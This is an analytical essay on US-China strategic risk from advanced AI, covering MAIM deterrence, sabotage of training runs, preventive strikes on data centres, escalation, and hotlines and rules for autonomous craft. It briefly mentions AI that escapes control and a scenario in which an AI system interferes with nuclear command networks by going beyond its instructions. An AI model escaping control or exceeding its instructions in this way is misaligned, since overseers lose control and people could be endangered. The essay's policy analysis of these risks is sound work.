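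Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as a danger sign an "intelligence recursion", in which AI would carry out AI research with no help from people and each generation would design the next. But Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a process may already have begun, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. A foreign spy would have to tell whether AI does most of a company's research or all of it, and the company itself might not be sure.

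*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the strategy assumes outsiders can detect some level of progress while they still have time to intervene. It argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold.

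A vague red line works well when the other side can easily stay far from it. For example, no country needs to shut down the American power grid. AI companies, however, routinely automate parts of their research, and each step brings them closer to a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Delaney points out that a government could exploit a vague line by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. A government could also cross its rival's line by accident.

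China might also underestimate the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore follow every American training run and still think none of them mattered.

### Whether sabotage would work

An attacker could corrupt the data or code used in a training run, damage the power supply, or block deliveries of chips. The chip supply chain is fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. A country could protect itself by moving computers underground or spreading a training run over many sites, but that would take time and money it could otherwise spend on better AI. Delaney adds that China might only need to claim it had hidden malicious code in an American model. If the US military could not rule this out, it might not trust the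 model with anything important.

Sabotage may gain China less time than this suggests. Delaney counts it as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. China is probably six to nine months behind, so a six-month delay would bring it roughly level at best, and only if American companies did nothing useful in the meantime and China kept working at full speed. To stop the United States from pulling ahead again, China would have to repeat the attack against defenders who now knew what to look for.

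The attacker's aim also matters. If China slowed American AI while expanding its own, Americans would see this as an attempt to win the race by force. If China offered to slow down as well, Washington would have more reason to settle. Delaney thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also be willing to accept limits on itself.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

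The political scientist Michael Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would start a war on uncertain intelligence. Threats may also fail because, as Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others point out, a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope it isn't attacked.

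Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop the rival. A government could begin with minor sabotage and increase it gradually, to show that it was serious and give both sides time to talk. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and if it refused every request to negotiate, the attacker would at least have a clearer idea of its intentions. The attacker could also direct its threats at the most dangerous methods of developing AI, to push the rival towards safer ones.

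To send a message through gradual sabotage, China would also have to prove that it has a secret capability without making that capability useless. If it conceals its role in an attack on an American data centre, the Americans may blame a software fault, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and the message will be lost. If it breaks in openly, they will close the gap it used, and retaliation becomes much more likely if Beijing publicly claims the sabotage.

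Beijing's reputation would also be a problem. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so American officials might dismiss one about AI.

### Whether the victim would hold back

MAIM relies on each side's readiness to strike first to keep the peace, which reverses an important part of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side's second-strike capability left the other nothing to gain by striking first. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments search every report about the other's AI for a reason to attack.

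Hendrycks and Khoja think this complaint is really about the race to superintelligence. They argue that states that feared for their survival would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps and open discussion would make it less chaotic. They also say MAIM does not need the victim to know who attacked it, because the chance of losing the project is itself a deterrent.

That reply deals with deterrence but not with the danger of escalation. A victim that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong country. If Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI, crippled an American data centre, Washington could easily suspect China. American companies also use the data centres that train AI for ordinary business and government work, so an attack meant to stop one training run might shut down hospitals or military logistics. The victim might then see an operation that the attacker considered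 limited as an attack on the whole country.

Past restraint after cyberattacks gives some hope that both sides would keep covert sabotage secret, but it gives no reason to hope for similar restraint after missile strikes.

### How likely sabotage is

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The result would be 15 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. The 25 per cent figure is a considered guess, and it is not the chance of armed conflict, because China might cause the delay entirely through hacking.

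*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND game theory study, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome between the United States and China. A simpler game with invented payoffs shows how this can happen.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **US sabotages** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

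If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back.

Root also extends the RAND model to include dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, and finds that these could make cooperation possible. In the invented game, suppose any sabotage makes both sides hurry and neglect safety, which harms each by 2 points. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by sabotaging. It should still sabotage a rival that sabotages, since it then gets 0 instead of –1. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

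### When leaders might use force

A military attack on an AI programme would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make such attacks tempting and apply them to AGI. According to a summary in Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe, and is greatest if they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and to give whoever develops it first a lasting lead.

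These beliefs correspond to the size and speed of the power shift in Powell's model of a rising rival. A leader who expects AGI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, or who expects to copy it within a year, has little to gain from a war over it. The decision to attack also depends on the chances of success and the likely response, which for the United States and China includes nuclear weapons.

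*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of the study, considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This conflicts with MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks.

That result makes sense. A country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, while one that is behind has to guess whether its rival's project will succeed. AGI may also give the leader better weapons and cyber tools, and so less to fear from retaliation. China, which is now behind, would have to attack a stronger opponent on weaker evidence, and it could still try to catch up instead.

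If AGI first appeared in the United States, China might be more likely to be attacked than to attack. That conclusion depends on leaders believing that a monopoly on AGI is worth a war, and few seem to believe this at present. Mazarr finds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

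*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS paper by former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that US officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might prevent Chinese developers from reaching AGI. It also advises the government to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first.

Stokes treats force as the last of several options. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that sabotage by infiltration or hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and describes bombs and missiles as the option with the greatest risk of escalation. At an event in September 2026 he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. They would also have to choose targets and weapons, and judge whether the strikes would lead to a general war. William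 Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea of bombing data centres over their possible future use the height of recklessness.

Other parts of Stokes's argument make a strike harder to justify. CNAS does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might fail. AGI is also less central to China's AI industry than to Silicon Valley's. And it may arrive so gradually that nobody can say when a country has it, which would leave no obvious moment to attack.

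A government can plan a strike without intending to carry it out, and one that has thought a strike through may be less likely to order it in a panic. But plans can frighten the other side. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compared the proposal to terrorism and warned that its ideas could enter official policy as people move between think tanks and government. A Chinese planner who took that warning seriously would have a reason to hide or protect data centres, which would make China's AI progress harder to observe.

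China has been building large computing centres in its north and west, including in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. Gansu and Inner Mongolia also contain two of China's three new missile silo fields. Chinese commanders who saw American bombers or missiles heading there could not quickly tell whether the target was the computing centres or the nuclear deterrent. If China were by then ready to launch on warning, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to do so.

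American officials faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when they considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test. They raised the subject with the Soviet Union, but President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China could do far less damage to the United States then than it can now, and its nuclear programme was easier to identify than an AI programme is.

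### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

Missiles and drones have already hit data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked some American military capabilities offline.

Iran's strikes show that large data centres are vulnerable and that a government at war may treat a private company's computers as a military target. They are a poor guide to a preventive attack on an AI programme because Iran was already fighting, was not trying to stop anyone from developing AGI, and hit buildings in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

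Iran's strikes are more useful as a guide to where such attacks might happen. Under the dispute rules, force against territory is directed at the state that governs it, so the strikes would count as attacks on the Emirates and Bahrain, whoever owned the computers. American AI companies are building data centres in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent them elsewhere in Asia. A government that wanted to damage its rival's AI without hitting the rival's homeland could attack one of these sites. It might expect a milder response, but it would bring another country into the dispute, possibly one that the United States has promised to defend.

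### From sabotage to missiles

Delaney lists possible Chinese actions in order of increasing severity, such as hacking, unattributed sabotage, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, ending with the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear options include explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics over a wide area. Under the dispute rules, a similar sequence would become a militarised dispute surprisingly late.

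| Action against an AI programme | Militarised dispute? |
|---|---|
| Stealing a model or spying on a laboratory | No |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | No |
| Hiring criminals to cut a data centre's power | No, if the state hides its part |
| Secretly killing researchers | No, if the state hides its part |
| Openly wrecking equipment through a military cyberattack | Probably, level 4 |
| Publicly threatening to bomb a data centre | Yes, level 2 |
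| Moving bombers within range as a warning | Yes, level 3 |
| Striking a data centre with missiles | Yes, level 4 |

Several of the secret actions do more harm than a public threat. The two countries could therefore be killing each other's citizens before any militarised dispute began, and both governments would enter it angry and with earlier attacks to avenge. Such a dispute would probably be more dangerous than one that started with a patrol, even if both began at the same hostility level.

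Governments might also stop escalating well before the first public threat. If an attack is secret, the victim can pretend that nothing has happened, as a government can when it loses a drone. Pretending is easier when a training run fails than when a well-known scientist dies.

### Making an attack less attractive

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets out one of two strategies based on resilience that RAND researchers have proposed. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

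Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres, keep up in AI research, and watch the other closely. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to do much on their own. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small advances, and so will never give one country a sudden chance to dominate. If he is wrong, a country that kept its promise could miss its chance to stop the other from dominating.

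Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways of preventing an attack into making it fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and giving the rival reasons to prefer peace. Threats of punishment work badly against hacking and other deniable attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. This favours protection, which works regardless of who the attacker is.

If better protection stops China from slowing an American project by hacking, China has to choose between accepting the project and using missiles. Supporters of MAIM take this disadvantage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against strengthening data centres in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should leave some weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and build data centres far from towns and military bases so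 that fewer people die in an attack.

American companies could hardly accept advice to leave their systems open to cyberattack, since the same weaknesses would let criminals and other governments steal their models. Better cyber defences would probably reduce the total number of attacks, because a government willing to hack a data centre will usually be unwilling to bomb one. However, any remaining attacks would be more likely to be military.

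## Agreements and channels that could limit the risk

The United States and China have telephone lines, regular meetings and written rules meant to keep a collision or a misread manoeuvre from turning into a fight. Officials designed nearly all of them for crewed ships and aircraft, and Beijing has often stopped using them when relations were worst. In 2026 the two governments began adding arrangements for AI.

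### What should happen after a near miss

If a Chinese warship cuts across the bow of an American cruiser, as one did in 2013, the two captains should first follow the agreed rules for encounters. According to World Journal's *美中兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄*, which relays the South China Morning Post, the two militaries signed two memorandums in 2014, one on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet and the other on notice of major military activities. In 2015 they added an annex on air encounters, which includes a rule against rude gestures by pilots. Ships are supposed to identify themselves by radio, state their intentions, keep a safe distance and avoid pointing weapons at each other.

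If the captains can't resolve an incident, more senior officials can call their counterparts. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the defence ministries have had one since 2008. The caller would want to know whether a person had ordered the manoeuvre.

Officers would review the incident months later at the maritime safety talks, which the two countries set up under a 1998 agreement. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November and reviewed how well each had followed the encounter rules. These talks can correct bad habits but can't manage a crisis in progress. Experts cited in Kommersant's *SCMP* think the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but would be inadequate in a confrontation over Taiwan.

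### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

After the EP-3 collision in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China's defence minister refused a call after the balloon shootdown in 2023.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to how the Chinese system works. Nobody in it wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A faster telephone line would not shorten that delay.

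China also suspends talks to show displeasure. It cancelled the maritime safety talks, a defence policy meeting and contacts between regional commanders after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington has done the same, cutting military contacts after the EP-3 collision. The presidents agreed to restore communication in November 2023, but according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two sides then made little use of the hotline.

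A phone call between military leaders has helped at least once. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. The two already knew each other, and there had been no incident that Beijing needed to agree on a position about before they spoke.

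Personal ties between American and Chinese commanders matter more after the purges in the PLA. *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting* (Hai, 2026) describes the first meeting between Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, and Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. They met in Canada at the end of August 2026. World Journal reports a plan for crisis channels at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders.

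China was keener than the United States on a proposed memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. On 26 September China announced that the two sides would sign it as soon as possible, but the White House left it off its own list of results from that week's summit. In mid-November, according to Kommersant, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department still disagreed about what the memorandum should cover.

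### Craft with nobody aboard

The 2014 encounter rules have no separate section on uncrewed craft. They build on a code that Pacific navies adopted the same year, which uses the law of the sea's definition of a warship. Under that definition, a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An uncrewed boat is therefore not a warship on a strict reading, though a government could argue that the boat's remote operators are its crew.

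The general rules for preventing collisions at sea apply to vessels of every kind, so an uncrewed boat has to give way when a crewed one would. But those rules don't cover switching on a targeting radar or flying a swarm towards a ship. They also don't establish who may pick up a drone from the water, which the Chinese and US governments argued about in 2016.

Radio procedures are also a problem, because an autonomous craft that has lost its link to its remote operator cannot answer a call from another ship unless its designers gave it some way to reply. The other ship's captain might take its silence for hostility.

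The military rules also leave out China's coastguard and its fishing fleet, although trawlers helped harass the USNS Impeccable. An agreement that covered only naval drones would still let China use coastguard drones.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this, and China repeated it in its summary of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

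Chinese and American experts had already discussed human control of nuclear launches in unofficial talks, and it was one of the points on which they agreed. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened these talks since 2019. The participants first found that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024 (Brookings, 2025).

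*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the Lima statement a valuable first step. Two former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treat it as only a starting point, because AI could also enter early warning and command systems. A president could personally order a launch because of a false alarm from software and still comply with the statement. That gap matters more if China adopts launch on warning.

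After the statement, the two governments did not define human control or set out a way to check it, and they held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. China's list of results, printed in El Imparcial's *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House list in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also includes both, though it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two lists together are stronger evidence of an agreement than either would be alone.

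Plans for the channel are still vague. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had given no starting date and had not said which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The table compares his account with the summary by China's state news agency, Xinhua. His account comes from the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Xinhua's summary comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued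 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Military decisions | AI safety risks in general |
| Role for people | To be "involved" | To keep AI under human control |
| Decisions covered | "Any" at one point, "major" operations at others | None named |
| Presented as | An agreement between the presidents | Something Xi called for |

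The Chinese account is compatible with the American one but doesn't confirm it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to TRT World, China's defence ministry had said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, so Beijing probably wouldn't object to the principle.

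Even on Bessent's account, the understanding would do little to prevent the incidents most likely to start a dispute. An uncrewed boat firing on another would hardly count as a major military operation. In the 2026 near-boarding of the Chinese ship, people were involved at every stage, but a false AI report misled them.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In September 2026, two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals for a crisis in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the affected government has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the interference. The system might instead have malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or been taken over by someone else.

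Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks by either China or the United States on the other's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. AsiaOne reports that Jiang is particularly worried about automatic defences, because one country's software might respond to suspicious activity and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

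Sisson's rule could backfire without Jiang's hotline. If Washington believed that China let only people start such attacks, it would be more likely to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

A hotline message would also have to contain more than a denial, because a guilty government would deny responsibility too. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) suggests a short template covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, any signs of faked data and the steps taken to contain the problem. The purpose would be to find out whether the fault was real and spreading before addressing blame.

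An example with invented numbers shows how such a message could reduce suspicion of Beijing. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing ordered the attack. If Beijing did not order it, there is an 80 per cent chance that China would call within ten minutes with instructions for stopping the program, compared with 10 per cent if it did, because the instructions would ruin the operation. After such a call, the officials should lower their estimate that Beijing ordered the attack to about 3 per cent.

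If no call came within ten minutes, the estimate would rise to 53 per cent. Silence is alarming when a hotline usually works, so an innocent government could make matters worse by being slow to call. If Chinese officials needed days to approve any message, as Freeman describes, Washington could infer almost nothing from silence and the estimate would stay near 20 per cent.

Both sides also need to know that a caller is genuine. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposes that they agree on ways to verify voices and texts, and promise never to fake each other's official messages. The proposal is somewhat urgent because the PLA has requested deepfake tools.

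Neither government has endorsed the September proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the official dialogue as arms control and argues that agreed red lines are more than the dialogue can achieve in its next phase. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial talks with Brookings, suggests starting with the use of AI by criminals and other non-state actors, the area where the two governments' interests conflict least.

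### Why software limits are hard to check

Arms control inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to fire. Its owner could also change that setting after the inspectors had left.

Vaynman and Volpe described the overlap between civilian and military AI. Kahl points out that even among military machines, an outsider can seldom tell which contain AI. Neither side would let inspectors read its code, and reading the code of a system based on a neural network might not reveal how it would behave, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers.

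Proof that a person approved an attack would not show that they had considered it properly. In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua points out that the human role is a formality in many systems. Someone who approves 200 targets in ten minutes has, on average, three seconds for each. Records of every decision would help, but a government could edit them before handing them over.

### Rules that crews can check for themselves

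Some measures need no inspectors because each country can see for itself whether the other is complying. Kahl proposes that each country give notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems. A captain who knew that 200 drones would take off at noon would be less likely to mistake them for an attack. The other country could use ships and satellites to check whether the exercise took place where and when it was announced.

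Distance rules are just as easy to check. Two uncrewed boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each close a 300-metre gap in about ten seconds, while a 2,000-metre gap gives their supervisors just over a minute. A minimum distance would also prevent the chain reaction described earlier, in which one boat's targeting radar comes on at 300 metres and the other fires in response.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other forces. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking the craft to show how autonomous they are. A captain who saw the marks or lights would know not to expect an answer from a pilot. But a rival could also use them to identify craft it could shoot at without killing anyone, so marking might reduce misunderstandings and increase deliberate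 attacks.

Agreeing on shared terms would require even less of the two governments. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China told a United Nations meeting in 2022 that autonomous weapons are unacceptable if, among other things, nobody can stop them once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description, so both governments could promise "human control" and mean quite different things by it. Jiang therefore wants them to agree on a definition.

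Kahl also suggests that both sides promise to require a person's approval before using any weapon in a routine encounter. This would cover the patrols and intercepts that the Shenzhen understanding seems to leave out. Nobody could check compliance in advance, but both navies would gain by keeping the promise, since neither wants its own boat to start a fight by mistake.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum for such questions, modelled on the maritime safety talks. They think talks of this kind last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

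### What each side suspects

Chinese officials have long suspected that transparency helps American intelligence. The weaker side has more to lose by revealing what it can do, and a description of how the PLA tests its software could show the Pentagon where that software fails. Beijing also objects to the use of AI safety as a pretext for restricting its access to technology.

Another Chinese objection is that safety rules would make American patrols safer, when China wants them to stop. Chinese officials have told their American counterparts that such rules are like a seat belt for a driver who wants to speed. After the May 2026 talks in Hawaii, the Chinese military repeated its opposition to close-in reconnaissance, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

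The seat-belt argument, that safety rules can encourage people to take more risks, is sound in principle. If rules halved the chance of a collision on each flight but the United States then flew three times as often, collisions would rise by half. But there is no good evidence that the 2014 rules had this effect, and the United States was flying these missions long before it had any rules for them.

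Americans who distrust the talks think Beijing uses them to gain time. After the September summit, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rates the potential for cooperation on the norms of conflict as low and recommends that the United States extend its lead instead. China's habit of suspending talks is another reason for doubt, because Beijing can cut off any new channel too.

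Both suspicions are strongest when an agreement would limit or reveal what AI can do. They are much weaker for a rule setting a minimum distance between boats, which would not slow anyone's research or reveal any code. Bessent similarly thought the Shenzhen understanding would not affect the competition over AI.

### The 1972 agreement

American and Soviet warships harassed each other through much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Naval officers reported incidents through attachés and met every year to review them.

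The agreement set no minimum distance, because the Soviet side wanted one but the Americans refused. It also did not cover drones, since it defined aircraft as "manned" and warships as having crews.

By a commonly cited American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the agreement may not have been the cause. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two countries' first nuclear arms limits the same week as the agreement, and relations were improving generally. The early 1980s are a better test because relations then became much worse. Sean Lynn-Jones reviewed the record in 1985 and judged the agreement a success. The annual meetings had continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983.

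The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well when one side was defending a legal claim. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to pass through its territorial waters. Most encounters between China and the United States resemble that case more than the reckless seamanship of the 1960s. The rules that the two countries agreed in 2014 were in force throughout the 180 risky intercepts of 2021–23. If Chinese leaders ordered those intercepts as part of a campaign, better rules would not have stopped them.

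The Soviet navy, like the American one, sailed all over the world, so its crews needed protection as much as American crews did. Chinese ships have mostly met American ones near China, which gives Beijing less reason to want rules that would restrict its own ships there. But China has begun sending ships close to the United States. A spy ship watched American exercises off Hawaii in 2014, and warships have since patrolled near Alaska. As China sends more crews and drones that far, it will have more use for the protection such rules offer.
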